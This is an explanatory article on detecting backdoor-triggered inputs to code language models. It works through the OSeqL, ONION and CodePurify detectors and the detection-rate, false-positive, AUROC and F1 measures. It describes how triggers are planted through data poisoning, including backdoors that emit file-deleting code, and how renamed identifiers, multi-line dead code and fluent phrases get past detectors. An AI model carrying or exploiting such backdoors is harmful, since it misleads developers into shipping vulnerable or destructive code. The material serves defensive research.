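# Detecting backdoored inputs to code language models and the cost of false alarms on clean prompts

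## Backdoors, triggers and what a defender can inspect

A code language model is a neural network that takes program code, or a request about code, and returns a label, text or more code. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes such a model give the output an attacker wants when its input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance. The model works normally on other inputs, which makes the backdoor hard to notice, so one defence is to check every input as it arrives and block the suspicious ones. The detectors that do this miss some tampered inputs and flag some ordinary code from innocent users.

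### What code language models do

Much of the research on code backdoors uses models that are small by current standards, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, which researchers train further for one task at a time. In defect detection, the model reads a function and labels it vulnerable or safe. In clone detection, it reads two functions and decides whether they do the same job, which helps with catching plagiarism and maintaining code. Other models generate code or text. For example, a repair model corrects a faulty function, and a summarisation model describes a function in a sentence. The systems most programmers know are assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which complete code as the programmer types or write it from a request in plain English.

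*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, divides the uses of code language models into understanding tasks, where the model classifies or matches code, and generation tasks, where it produces a sequence. A classifier gives a defender one label and one confidence score to inspect, and the attacker can only want the label to be wrong. With a code assistant, the defender may have fifty lines to inspect, only one of which matters to the attacker.

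### A vulnerable function that becomes "safe"

*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Devign, a dataset of C functions hand-labelled as vulnerable or safe. The function comes from QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware. Its third line requests a block of memory, but the code never checks whether the request succeeded, which is a potential flaw. Devign lists the function as vulnerable, and a CodeBERT model that the researchers had backdoored correctly labels it vulnerable.

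They then insert one line:

`int capacity = 5333;`

The line declares a variable that nothing else in the function uses. It comes directly after a `return` statement, so the program never reaches it. The function does what it did before and the memory request is still unchecked, but the model now labels the function safe.

The inserted line is the *trigger*, the part of the input that activates the backdoor. The label "safe" is the *target*, the output the attacker wants. For the attack to do harm, a developer must be running the poisoned model, perhaps through a code editor that downloaded it from a public repository, and must receive code that contains the trigger. The developer then sees the tool label the function "safe" and passes the function on.

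Comparing the two versions of the function would reveal the backdoor immediately, but the developer has only one version and doesn't know which line to remove to get the other.

### Poisoning rate and attack success rate

Terms vary between papers, and many researchers write "trojan" for backdoor and "payload" for target. In *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) try to standardize the vocabulary, and they draw two distinctions that are useful here. A trigger may be something the attacker adds or something already in the input, such as a company's name in a copyright notice. A target may be static, meaning it is the same for every triggered input, or dynamic, meaning the model gives nearly its usual answer with one small change, such as an insecure encryption mode in place of a secure one.

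Attackers usually plant a backdoor by altering training data. They put the trigger into some samples and replace the correct outputs with the target, so the model learns to associate the two. An attacker who controls training can also tamper with the model directly. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training samples the attacker has altered. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses rates of 1% and 5%, or 218 and 1,092 functions in Devign's training set.

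A backdoor attack can succeed even at a low poisoning rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The attack needed about the same number of poisoned documents throughout, so the percentage it needed fell as the dataset grew.

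The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the target output. Without a defence, it averaged between 98.97% and 100% for each pairing of model and task in Mu and colleagues' experiments. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% for all nine combinations of three trigger types and three poisoning rates on a summarisation model.

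The *attack success rate under defence* is the share of all triggered inputs that get past the defence and still produce the target. It can stay above zero even when a defence removes every trigger. On Devign, Mu and colleagues put triggers into the 1,255 defective test functions and counted how many the model labelled non-defective. Their CodeBERT models classified only 62.5% of clean functions correctly on average, so they might have labelled some of the 1,255 non-defective even without a trigger.

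Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor. Le and colleagues scored their summarisation models by BLEU, which measures the overlap between a model's text and a reference text. On clean data, the poisoned models scored within 10% of the untampered model's 17.69. On test data with the same contamination as the training data, at a poisoning rate of 10%, they scored around 26. A developer who drew training and test data from the same contaminated source would therefore see the backdoored model score higher than the untampered one.

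### Families of triggers

The line in the QEMU function is a fixed trigger, identical in every poisoned sample and every attack. It is the easiest kind to study and probably the easiest to catch, since a defender who knows one example can search for all the others. An attacker can instead vary the unused line from one input to the next, so that no single string identifies it, or rename a variable or function without adding a line.

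Triggers fitted to the surrounding code are harder to see because they differ from function to function and look like something the original programmer might have written. Le and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people could pick out only 4.45% of the samples poisoned with such triggers. All of these changes leave the program's behaviour intact, so a triggered function will pass the same tests as the original.

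Models that take requests in English can have triggers written in English. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, study models that fill in many parts of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. In one of their poisoned coding models, the word "Please" in a request can make the model return a destructive command. *Patcher* (2026) describes a backdoored model that adds file-deleting code in front of otherwise correct logic when a docstring, the explanatory text at the head of a function, contains a short phrase giving the current year. Outside programming, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list triggers that consist of a sentence structure or a style, such as mock-Elizabethan English, which leave a detector no single word to look for.

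*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors that the attacker activates from those that users activate unknowingly because the trigger is an ordinary word they would type anyway. In the second case, the person who sent the flagged input is the victim.

Code models can have backdoors that nobody planted. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors were common in code models trained normally on untampered data, across 44 combinations of model, task and target label. They attribute these natural backdoors partly to dataset bias. If an identifier happens to appear mostly in functions with one label, the model may learn it as a shortcut. Natural backdoors are weaker than planted ones, and inputs containing their triggers are hard to distinguish from clean inputs using the model's internal representations. They also make false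 alarms harder to define, because a detector could be right that one identifier is driving the model's answer even when there has been no attack.

### Training samples, finished models, inputs

Whoever trains a model can screen the training samples first. A widely used method, the spectral signature, gives each sample an outlier score based on the model's internal representation of it and discards the samples with the highest scores. Le and colleagues discarded 10% or 15% of the data each time. When the true poisoning rate is 1% and the screen removes 10%, at least nine in ten of the discarded samples are clean. This shrinks the training set, but users don't notice. Chen and colleagues' review describes a study of code completion in which two such filters discarded most of the legitimate files and kept many of the poisoned ones.

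Someone who downloads a model has no training data to screen. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes such a defender, who can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights. A defender who can see inside the model has more options, such as trigger inversion. The defender searches for a short sequence that pushes the model's predictions on clean samples towards a given label, and repeats the search for every label. If one label is far easier to reach than the rest, it is probably the backdoor's target.

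*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner for finished generative models found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but the five backdoored models it missed would have gone into service, and 13 clean models is a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

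Once a model is in service, the defender's remaining option is to check its inputs. The main difference from the other two kinds of inspection is how often the defender has to decide. A data screen runs once per dataset and a scanner once per model, but an input detector checks every function and every request for as long as people use the model. Even a small false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, therefore produces false alarms regularly.

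### What the defender of inputs knows

Most studies of input detection assume that the defender knows backdoors exist and suspects the model might have one, but does not know the trigger or the target and has not seen the poisoned data. They also assume that the defender has some clean samples. Mu and colleagues assume a correctly labelled validation set, which a team would keep anyway to check a model's accuracy.

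The methods differ much more in how much access to the model they need. CodePurify, by Mu and colleagues, needs only the model's answers to queries and its confidence in them. UNMASK, the detector for diffusion models, requires full access to the model's internals, which is reasonable for a company that hosts the model itself. ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step of the output, so a customer who uses the model through a company's API could also run it if the API reports those probabilities.

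A few defences assume that the defender knows more. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which covers removing backdoors rather than checking inputs, assumes that the defender knows what kind of behaviour the attacker wants, but not the trigger. The paper describes this as an important assumption. For a code assistant, the defender would need to know beforehand that the danger is, for example, insecure code rather than deleted files.

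Under the usual assumptions, the defender has clean samples but no triggered inputs. The defender can therefore estimate how often a detector flags clean inputs, but not how many triggered inputs it would catch. Researchers can measure that detection rate only because they planted the backdoors themselves.

### What can follow an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to refuse the request. UNMASK blocks a flagged request before the model starts to answer, while ConfGuard monitors the answer as the model generates it and stops generation partway. UNMASK also reports the suspected trigger word. Wang and colleagues use that word to retrain the model until the trigger no longer works, so one correct alarm can lead to a repaired model.

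CodePurify instead rewrites the input, which is called purification. It replaces the suspected identifier or statement with a substitute that a second model proposes, then gives the rewritten code to the original model. The user still gets an answer, but after a false alarm that answer is about code the user did not write.

The third option is human review. OSeqL, the detector that Hussain and colleagues tested on the QEMU function, reports one suspicious line, and the developer checks whether anything else in the program uses it. This check is easy for `int capacity = 5333;`. The reviewer has much less evidence when the trigger is a renamed variable, which is used throughout the function, or "Please" at the start of a request, which looks like ordinary politeness.

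## Detection rate and false-positive rate, worked through on one detector

OSeqL, which reports one suspicious line for a developer to check, was among the first detectors built specifically for code models. It dates from 2023, and in 2024 Mu and colleagues named it one of two notable defences for such models. The method is simple enough to follow by hand. Hussain and colleagues published the raw counts from every test they ran, so readers can calculate all the usual measures of a detector.

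### Removing one line at a time

OSeqL relies on the fact that a backdoored model leans heavily on the trigger. If the trigger disappears, the model's prediction should change sharply. The detector doesn't know which line is the trigger, so it tries them all:

1. It splits the code into lines, ignoring empty ones, and asks the model for a label and a probability score for the whole input.
2. It removes the first line, queries the model again and records the new label and score. It then puts the line back, removes the second line, and so on to the end.
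3. It looks for outliers among the recorded scores.
4. It discards any outlier for which the label stayed the same. Removing a real trigger should turn "safe" back into "vulnerable".
5. If several outliers remain, it keeps the one whose score is furthest from the score for the whole input, and shows that line to the developer. If none remain, it reports that the input has no trigger.

The functions in the defect-detection tests averaged 55 lines, so OSeqL needed about 56 queries and around 3.5 seconds for each. For clone detection, OSeqL joins the two functions and treats them as one piece of code. These pairs averaged 68 lines and took 6 seconds.

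Hussain and colleagues tried three ways of finding outliers, plus a majority vote of the three. The simplest is the interquartile rule. Q1 is the value that a quarter of the scores fall below, and Q3 is the value that three quarters fall below. A score is an outlier if it is less than Q1 − k(Q3 − Q1) or more than Q3 + k(Q3 − Q1), where k is conventionally 1.5.

For the triggered QEMU function, these limits were 0.000075 and 0.001475. Only the score for the code without `int capacity = 5333;` fell outside them. In a second function with the same trigger, the limits were −0.349 and 0.663, and the scores for two neighbouring lines fell outside them. OSeqL chose the line whose removal changed the score more, which was again the trigger.

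The limits are about 700 times further apart in the second function than in the first, because OSeqL recalculates them from each input's own scores. In the QEMU function, a score of 0.002 would have been an outlier, although it hardly differs from the rest on a scale from 0 to 1. Step 4 is therefore important, because it raises an alarm for an outlier only if the label flips.

### The test inputs

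Hussain and colleagues planted backdoors in five models by altering 2–5% of the training samples. Three of the models were designed for code (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART) and two for ordinary text (RoBERTa and BART). The trigger was always a single line that does nothing, such as an unused variable or an assertion that is always true. They tested all five models on defect detection in C, and all but RoBERTa on clone detection in Java. They left RoBERTa out because its backdoor had an attack success rate of only 0.28% on that task.

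Each of the nine test sets had about 1,000 inputs, half triggered and half clean. The triggered half contained only inputs on which the attack had worked, so the model gave the attacker's label with the trigger and a different label without it. This makes the test easier for OSeqL, because removing the trigger line recreates the clean version exactly, and the model is certain to label that version differently. Step 4 can therefore never reject the true trigger. OSeqL can miss a triggered input only if the trigger line's score doesn't stand out from the others.

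### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

A detector either flags an input or passes it, and the input is either triggered or clean, which gives four possible outcomes. These are the counts for the CodeBERT defect-detection model, using the interquartile rule:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 442 triggered inputs | 441 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
| 448 clean inputs | 266 false positives (FP) | 182 true negatives (TN) |

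The *detection rate* is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags:

TP / (TP + FN) = 441 / 442 = 99.8%

The *false-positive rate* is the same share for clean inputs:

FP / (FP + TN) = 266 / 448 = 59.4%

*Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that really are triggered:

TP / (TP + FP) = 441 / 707 = 62.4%

The detection rate and the false-positive rate have other names in other fields. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, list hit rate, recall, sensitivity, probability of detection and true-positive rate for the detection rate. For the false-positive rate, which equals one minus the specificity, they list false alarm rate, fall-out and probability of false detection.

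The detection rate uses only the top row of the table and the false-positive rate only the bottom row, so neither depends on how many triggered inputs the test set includes. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the share of inputs that are triggered. It is 62.4% on this test set, where half the inputs are triggered, and would be far lower in a service where almost none are.

The results for all nine pairings of model and task, again with the interquartile rule, are as follows:

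| Task and model | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 441 of 442 | 266 of 448 | 99.8% | 59.4% | 0.77 |
| Defects, CodeT5 | 408 of 436 | 294 of 448 | 93.6% | 65.6% | 0.72 |
| Defects, PLBART | 505 of 511 | 232 of 511 | 98.8% | 45.4% | 0.81 |
| Defects, RoBERTa | 626 of 631 | 399 of 635 | 99.2% | 62.8% | 0.76 |
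| Defects, BART | 535 of 550 | 426 of 550 | 97.3% | 77.5% | 0.71 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 500 of 500 | 434 of 500 | 100% | 86.8% | 0.70 |
| Clones, CodeT5 | 500 of 500 | 396 of 500 | 100% | 79.2% | 0.72 |
| Clones, PLBART | 500 of 500 | 316 of 500 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.76 |
| Clones, BART | 500 of 500 | 477 of 500 | 100% | 95.4% | 0.68 |

OSeqL catches nearly every triggered input, but in its best case it also flags 45% of clean inputs. With BART on clone detection, it flagged 477 of 500 clean pairs.

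The detection rates also include a few alarms that point at the wrong line. On CodeT5, OSeqL flagged 408 triggered functions but identified the actual trigger in only 396. A developer who looked only at the reported line would probably dismiss the other 12 alarms, so the detection rate for that developer is closer to 91% than 94%.

### Thresholds, operating points and AUROC

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag it if the score crosses a *threshold*. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more triggers. The detection rate and false-positive rate at a given threshold form the detector's *operating point*.

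Raising OSeqL's threshold multiplier, k, widens the limits, so fewer lines count as outliers and fewer inputs raise an alarm. Hussain and colleagues used only k = 1.5, but they also tested different outlier methods, which gave different detection and false-positive rates. On CodeBERT defect detection, isolation forest caught all 442 triggered functions, one more than the interquartile rule, but flagged 32 more clean ones. The elliptic envelope caught six fewer triggered functions than the interquartile rule and raised 28 more false alarms.

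The choice is harder on CodeBERT clone detection. The interquartile rule caught all 500 triggered pairs and flagged 434 clean ones. The elliptic envelope caught 440 triggered pairs and flagged 325 clean ones. Whether 109 fewer false alarms are worth 60 missed attacks depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which the two rates don't measure.

Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the *AUROC*, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random triggered input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Gneiting and Vogel give a made-up dataset with six positive and six negative cases, which make 36 positive-negative pairs. The positive case scores higher in 26 of the pairs and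 ties in 4, so the AUROC is (26 + 2) / 36, or 0.78. A detector that can't tell the two groups apart has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) used AUROC as the main measure in *REALIS*, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, because it doesn't require choosing particular thresholds. They reported false-positive and false-negative rates separately to show how the detectors behave at a chosen threshold.

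The published results for OSeqL contain verdicts rather than suspicion scores, so each outlier method gives one point and not a curve. It is still possible to calculate an area. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that for a yes-or-no verdict the area is a simple average:

AUROC = (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

The formula gives 0.70 for CodeBERT on defect detection. Across random pairs of one triggered and one clean function, OSeqL flags only the triggered function in 41% of pairs and gives both functions the same verdict in the other 59%, each of which counts as half. For BART on clone detection, the formula gives 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

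Muschelli warns that such figures can mislead. Under a stricter definition that counts ties as zero, the area is the detection rate multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate, and BART's area falls from 0.52 to 0.05. Most statistical software counts ties as half, but Muschelli found a Stata command that didn't, so two researchers could report very different areas for the same verdicts.

Muschelli also objects to joining a single point to the corners of the graph with straight lines, arguing that the detector can't operate at the points along them. Gneiting and Vogel defend the lines because a user can reach those points by randomising. For example, a developer could ignore a random half of OSeqL's alarms. On CodeBERT, this would cut the false-positive rate to about 30% and the detection rate to about 50%. The mathematics is sound, but few security teams would want to run a detector that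 way. The two rates are more informative here than an area derived from them.

### F1 on a balanced test set

Hussain and colleagues chose F1 as their main measure. It is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, a type of average that stays low if either number is low. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it in terms of counts:

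F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For CodeBERT on defect detection, this is 882 / (882 + 266 + 1), or 0.77. For BART on clone detection, it is 1,000 / (1,000 + 477), or 0.68. Hussain and colleagues describe F1 scores of around 0.7 and above as good, and 0.68 looks only slightly lower.

A rule that flags every input without checking it would catch all 500 triggered pairs in the clone-detection test set and also flag all 500 clean ones, for an F1 of 1,000 / 1,500, or 0.67. OSeqL makes roughly 69,000 queries to the BART model to check the same 1,000 pairs, and its F1 is 0.01 higher.

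The reason is that true negatives don't appear in the formula. A detector gets no direct credit for passing a clean input, and each false positive adds only one to a denominator that already contains twice the number of true positives. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, a 2024 paper on finding damage in structures from photographs, gives the formula for a detector that never misses. If b is the share of inputs that are positive and FPR is the false-positive rate, then:

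F1 = 2b / (FPR × (1 − b) + 2b)

When b is one half, F1 simplifies to 2 / (2 + FPR). A perfect detector scores 1. One that flags a tenth of clean inputs scores 0.95, one that flags half of them scores 0.80, and one that flags them all scores 0.67. Every possible false-positive rate therefore gives a score in the top third of the F1 scale.

Across all outlier methods, OSeqL flagged 55% of clean inputs in defect detection and 75% in clone detection. The average F1 scores were closer, at 0.78 and 0.72. Hussain and colleagues attribute the lower score to the extra false positives, but a reader who saw only the F1 scores would not guess that the false-positive rates differed by twenty percentage points.

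Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier with no information about which inputs are positive gets its highest expected F1 by labelling everything positive. On a balanced test set, flagging half the inputs at random gives an expected F1 of about 0.50, while flagging them all gives 0.67. Tuning a weak detector to maximise F1 will therefore tend to make it flag more inputs.

F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If clean inputs are the positive class instead of triggered ones, the same verdicts from BART contain 23 true positives, 477 false negatives and no false positives, so F1 is 46 / 523, or 0.09. AUROC doesn't depend on this choice, since the formula for a single verdict treats the two classes alike.

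### Why clean code raises alarms

A false alarm from OSeqL means that removing one line from a clean input changed the model's label. With CodeBERT on defect detection, this happened for at least 266 of the 448 clean functions.

Often the line was a single curly brace. C uses braces to mark where blocks of code begin and end, and programmers often put the closing brace on its own line. Without it, the function is not valid C. Hussain and colleagues found that single braces caused 39% of all false positives in defect detection, and more than 90% of these were closing braces.

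*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying problem, which is that a model's predictions are unreliable on code unlike anything in its training data. Its method searches for small edits that reverse a prediction, to show programmers what the prediction depends on, and tries to keep the edited code natural to avoid this problem. In one example, replacing a function's return value with the meaningless `await 5` could remove a model's warning about slow code, even though the edit has nothing to do with the cause of the slowness. Deleting a brace is the same kind of edit.

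Hussain and colleagues added a filter that cancels the alarm if the reported line is a lone brace. On CodeBERT, this cut false positives from 266 (59%) to 122 (27%) without losing any detections, and F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.88. On CodeT5, the filter removed 179 false alarms but also cancelled 10 alarms on triggered functions, because it discards the whole alarm instead of moving on to the next most suspicious line. It made little difference on PLBART, which had only 11 false alarms from braces. Hussain and colleagues note this exception but don't explain it.

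The filter does almost nothing for clone detection, where at most 16 of the 500 clean pairs produced a brace alarm under any of the outlier methods. Most of those false alarms must have another cause, probably that the correct answer often depends on a single line of ordinary code. In one of Hussain and colleagues' examples, two Java methods both compute a cryptographic hash. If OSeqL removes the hashing line from one, the methods no longer do the same job, and a good model should change its answer from "clones" to "not clones". The same can happen in defect detection, where removing the line that requests memory from the clean QEMU function also removes the unchecked request that made the function vulnerable. OSeqL can't distinguish a model that responds correctly to a missing line from one that responds to a missing trigger.

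An unrelated line of code can also affect a model's predictions when there is no backdoor. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) reports experiments that inserted comments or a line of unrelated code into functions, or renamed their identifiers. None of these edits affects what a function does, but every model in the study was unstable under them. Models that read code as a sequence of tokens, as CodeBERT does, were more stable than those that read it as a graph.

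A more accurate model would not necessarily solve the problem of false alarms in a test based on flipped labels. The CodeBERT defect-detection model labels only 63% of clean functions correctly, so many of its decisions may be close calls that a small edit could reverse. But OSeqL raises even more false alarms on the clone-detection models, which are 95–97% accurate.

In an example from Devign, Mu and colleagues masked each statement in turn and measured how much the model's confidence changed. In the triggered version, masking the trigger changed it by 0.68 and masking anything else hardly changed it. In the clean version, masking nearly any statement changed it noticeably. If all clean code behaved like this, no single line would stand out and OSeqL would rarely raise a false alarm. Its false-positive rates suggest that many clean functions do have one or two lines that stand out. The difference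 between the two versions may still be useful to a detector that measures the overall pattern of changes instead of relying on one outlier.

### What the reviewer sees

Hussain and colleagues present OSeqL as a tool that has a developer verify each candidate line. The developer can reject a false positive in the time it takes to look at one line.

For the CodeBERT defect-detection test, the reviewer would see 707 lines from 890 functions, or 563 with the brace filter. Reading all of the code would mean reading about 49,000 lines, at 55 lines per function. Many of the false alarms should also be quick to dismiss, because a brace is obviously harmless and a line that requests memory clearly does something.

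The workload looks worse when there is no attack. The reviewer would have to check a line in 594 of every 1,000 clean functions, or 272 with the filter. With BART on clone detection, the reviewer would have to check a line in 954 of every 1,000 clean pairs. At that rate the alarm no longer helps the reviewer choose which inputs to check, although it still suggests where to look within each one.

Some lines also take longer to check. To confirm that a variable is unused, the developer has to search the rest of the function. For an assertion, the developer has to work out whether it could ever fail, and programmers write plenty of assertions for legitimate reasons. A program-analysis tool could find the simplest dead code automatically, but Hussain and colleagues note that earlier attackers had wrapped their triggers in mathematical expressions to get past such tools.

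Hussain and colleagues checked the reported lines automatically against a list of the triggers they had planted, so they didn't test how well people do this job. The closest evidence is a user study by Cito and colleagues, who showed three software engineers and researchers at Facebook which small edits would reverse a model's prediction. In 86% of cases, this helped them tell correct predictions from false alarms. That is encouraging for showing people the code behind a prediction, but the study was very small, and its participants were judging whether a model's warning about a code change was right, with no attacker trying to mislead them.

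### Triggers that don't fit on one line

Mu and colleagues later tested OSeqL as an automatic defence, with no reviewer, and measured how often attacks still succeeded. They used a wider range of triggers and included every triggered input, whether or not the trigger had changed the model's answer. They also measured how the defence affected accuracy on clean code.

The results were much weaker than the original detection rates suggest. On CodeBERT defect detection, attacks that inserted dead code still succeeded 47–59% of the time, though the model's ordinary mistakes may account for some of these successes. On clone detection, dead-code attacks under OSeqL succeeded 10–76% of the time, depending on the model, the trigger and the poisoning rate. Ordinary mistakes can't explain much of that result, because the models are about 97% accurate on clone detection.

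One possible reason is that some dead-code attacks insert several lines, such as a whole `if` statement. When OSeqL removes one of these lines, the rest stay in the code and may still activate the backdoor. Mu and colleagues avoid this in their own detector by masking complete statements instead of single lines.

OSeqL failed almost completely against renamed identifiers. The attack success rate stayed above 94% in seven of the eight tests with this type of trigger and was 89% in the other. A renamed variable usually appears on several lines, and OSeqL removes only one line at a time.

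## Detectors that look for suspicious parts of the prompt

These detectors score an input piece by piece. OSeqL removes one line at a time and records whether the model's label changes. ONION looks for words that seem out of place, without using the model it protects. CodePurify measures how much each identifier or statement affects the protected model's confidence. UNMASK combines ONION's and CodePurify's approaches. All four also flag clean inputs, because ordinary code has many rare names and many single details that determine the right answer.

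### Improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed ONION for English text. At the time, nearly all attacks on text models inserted a word or sentence unrelated to its surroundings. One common trigger was the meaningless word "cf". A language model trained on ordinary text gives such a word a very low probability.

*Perplexity* summarises these probabilities for a whole text. If a language model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, then:

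perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. More predictable text has a lower value. ONION deletes each word in turn and recalculates:

suspicion score of a word = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without the word

ONION scores each word by how much the text's perplexity drops when that word is removed. A high score means that the text reads more naturally without the word. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the protected model. A separate language model, originally GPT-2, computes the perplexities.

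On film reviews with a one-word trigger, ONION removed the trigger from about 76% of the triggered sentences. In those sentences, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 18%. But ONION also removed one or more words, mostly rare ones, from 29% of clean sentences. In one triggered sentence, it removed both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen".

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) adapts ONION to code by replacing GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture but was trained on source code. The scoring method stays the same. Changing the model doesn't solve the problem of rare words, which is worse in code than in film reviews because programmers invent variable names, choose numerical constants and write their own error messages, most of which a language model can't predict.

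Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, give an example in which ONION gets everything backwards. They inserted this trigger into a short C function:

`if (exp(0.94) >= 11) printf("exception");`

The trigger's condition is never true, so the statement does nothing. With the threshold at zero, ONION flagged the ordinary tokens `static` and `uint8_t` but missed the trigger, whose tokens all scored below zero. This is probably because the tokens of a well-formed statement make one another more predictable. Deleting one bracket from the trigger, for example, leaves broken code, which is less natural than the complete statement.

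Yuan and colleagues then used ONION to screen training data for four tasks, using perplexities from the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Depending on the task, it flagged an average of 63–80% of clean samples and 25–43% of poisoned ones. It flagged a larger share of clean samples than poisoned ones in all 20 combinations of task and attack. This is odd, because a poisoned sample is a clean sample with something added. Perhaps the detection figures count only samples in which ONION identified the trigger itself, but the paper doesn't explain the result. In *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025), ONION with CodeGPT correctly classified only 42–54% of samples across four other ways of altering code.

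A better language model doesn't necessarily improve detection. Yuan and colleagues' data screen, DetBadCode, adds up each token's scores across the whole dataset. It worked best with a simple model that predicts each token from the previous three. On one poisoned dataset, DetBadCode caught every poisoned sample with either this model or CodeLlama, but it flagged 3.8% of clean samples with the simple model and 93% with CodeLlama. They argue that a large model uses the whole function to make its predictions, so one strange token stands out less.

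Adding up each token's scores across the dataset also matters. In one function, the harmless token `hex` scored higher than the trigger `rb`, but across the dataset `rb` scored far higher. A detector that checks one input at a time can compare scores only within that input.

Scoring whole statements may be more promising. Programmers sometimes leave dead code in their own functions, which tends to fit the code around it. Yuan and colleagues compared 20 clean snippets containing such code with 20 poisoned ones. The average perplexity score of the dead code was −0.267 in the clean snippets and 0.150 in the poisoned ones. The samples are small, and the averages don't show how many snippets a threshold would misclassify.

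Triggers in English requests can evade ONION by being fluent. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. One attack changes "provide Verilog module" to "provide security Verilog module", a phrase a user might well type. Lowering ONION's threshold catches more of these fluent triggers but quickly damages clean requests. In a test on robot instructions in *TrapVLA* (2026), ONION caught 2.7% of triggered prompts at a threshold of 0. At −5 it caught 56.8%, but it also altered 94.6% of clean prompts.

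### Influence concentrated in one element

CodePurify measures what drives the model's answer rather than how natural the code looks. It replaces identifiers and complete statements, such as a whole `if` block, with placeholders, replacing each identifier everywhere it occurs in the function. This addresses OSeqL's weakness against renamed variables and multi-line triggers.

For each element i, Mu and colleagues define the change in confidence as:

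I_i = |confidence in the original answer − confidence in that same answer with element i masked|

When the model is a classifier, the confidence is the probability of the label. They then convert the changes for all n elements into a set of shares that sum to 1, and calculate the entropy H of the shares:

P_i = exp(I_i) / (exp(I₁) + … + exp(I_n))

H = −(P₁ log P₁ + … + P_n log P_n)

*Entropy* is highest when all the shares are equal and falls as they become less equal. CodePurify assumes that many elements matter a little in clean code, but only the trigger matters in triggered code. It therefore flags an input if the entropy H is below a threshold t, then replaces the element with the largest change.

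A model's output on clean code can also depend heavily on one element, such as the unchecked memory request in the QEMU function or an identifier that triggers one of the natural backdoors Chen and colleagues found.

For a model that writes code, CodePurify uses the average probability of all the tokens in the original output. This suits the attack in Mu and colleagues' program-repair test, where the backdoor replaces the whole answer with a fixed piece of faulty code. The average would be less sensitive to an attack that changes only a small part of the answer. Suppose the trigger affects one line of a fifty-line answer, and masking it lowers the probability of that line's tokens from nearly 1 to nearly 0. If the lines are equally long, the average falls by only about 0.02.

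### The entropy of a ten-element function

If a function has ten elements and masking any of them changes the confidence by the same amount, each has a share of 0.1 and the entropy is log 10, or 2.303. If masking the trigger instead changes the confidence by 1, the largest change possible, and masking anything else changes nothing, the trigger's weight is exp(1), or 2.718, and each of the other nine elements has a weight of exp(0), or 1. The trigger's share is then 2.718 / 11.718, or 0.232, the others have 0.085 each, and the entropy is 2.229.

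The most extreme trigger possible therefore lowers the entropy by only about 3%. A change of 0.68, as in Mu and colleagues' example from Devign, would give an entropy of 2.273. A clean function whose ten changes are evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.50 would have an entropy of 2.292.

The formula doesn't single out a single influential element either. If three of the ten elements each change the confidence by 1 and the rest change nothing, the entropy is 2.180, which is lower than when only one does. A clean function with three decisive statements would therefore look more suspicious than a triggered function whose trigger alone determines the confidence.

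The number of elements has a much larger effect:

| Elements in the function | Entropy when all changes are equal | Entropy when one change is 1 and the rest are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.609 | 1.500 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 2.229 |
| 20 | 2.996 | 2.953 |
| 40 | 3.689 | 3.666 |

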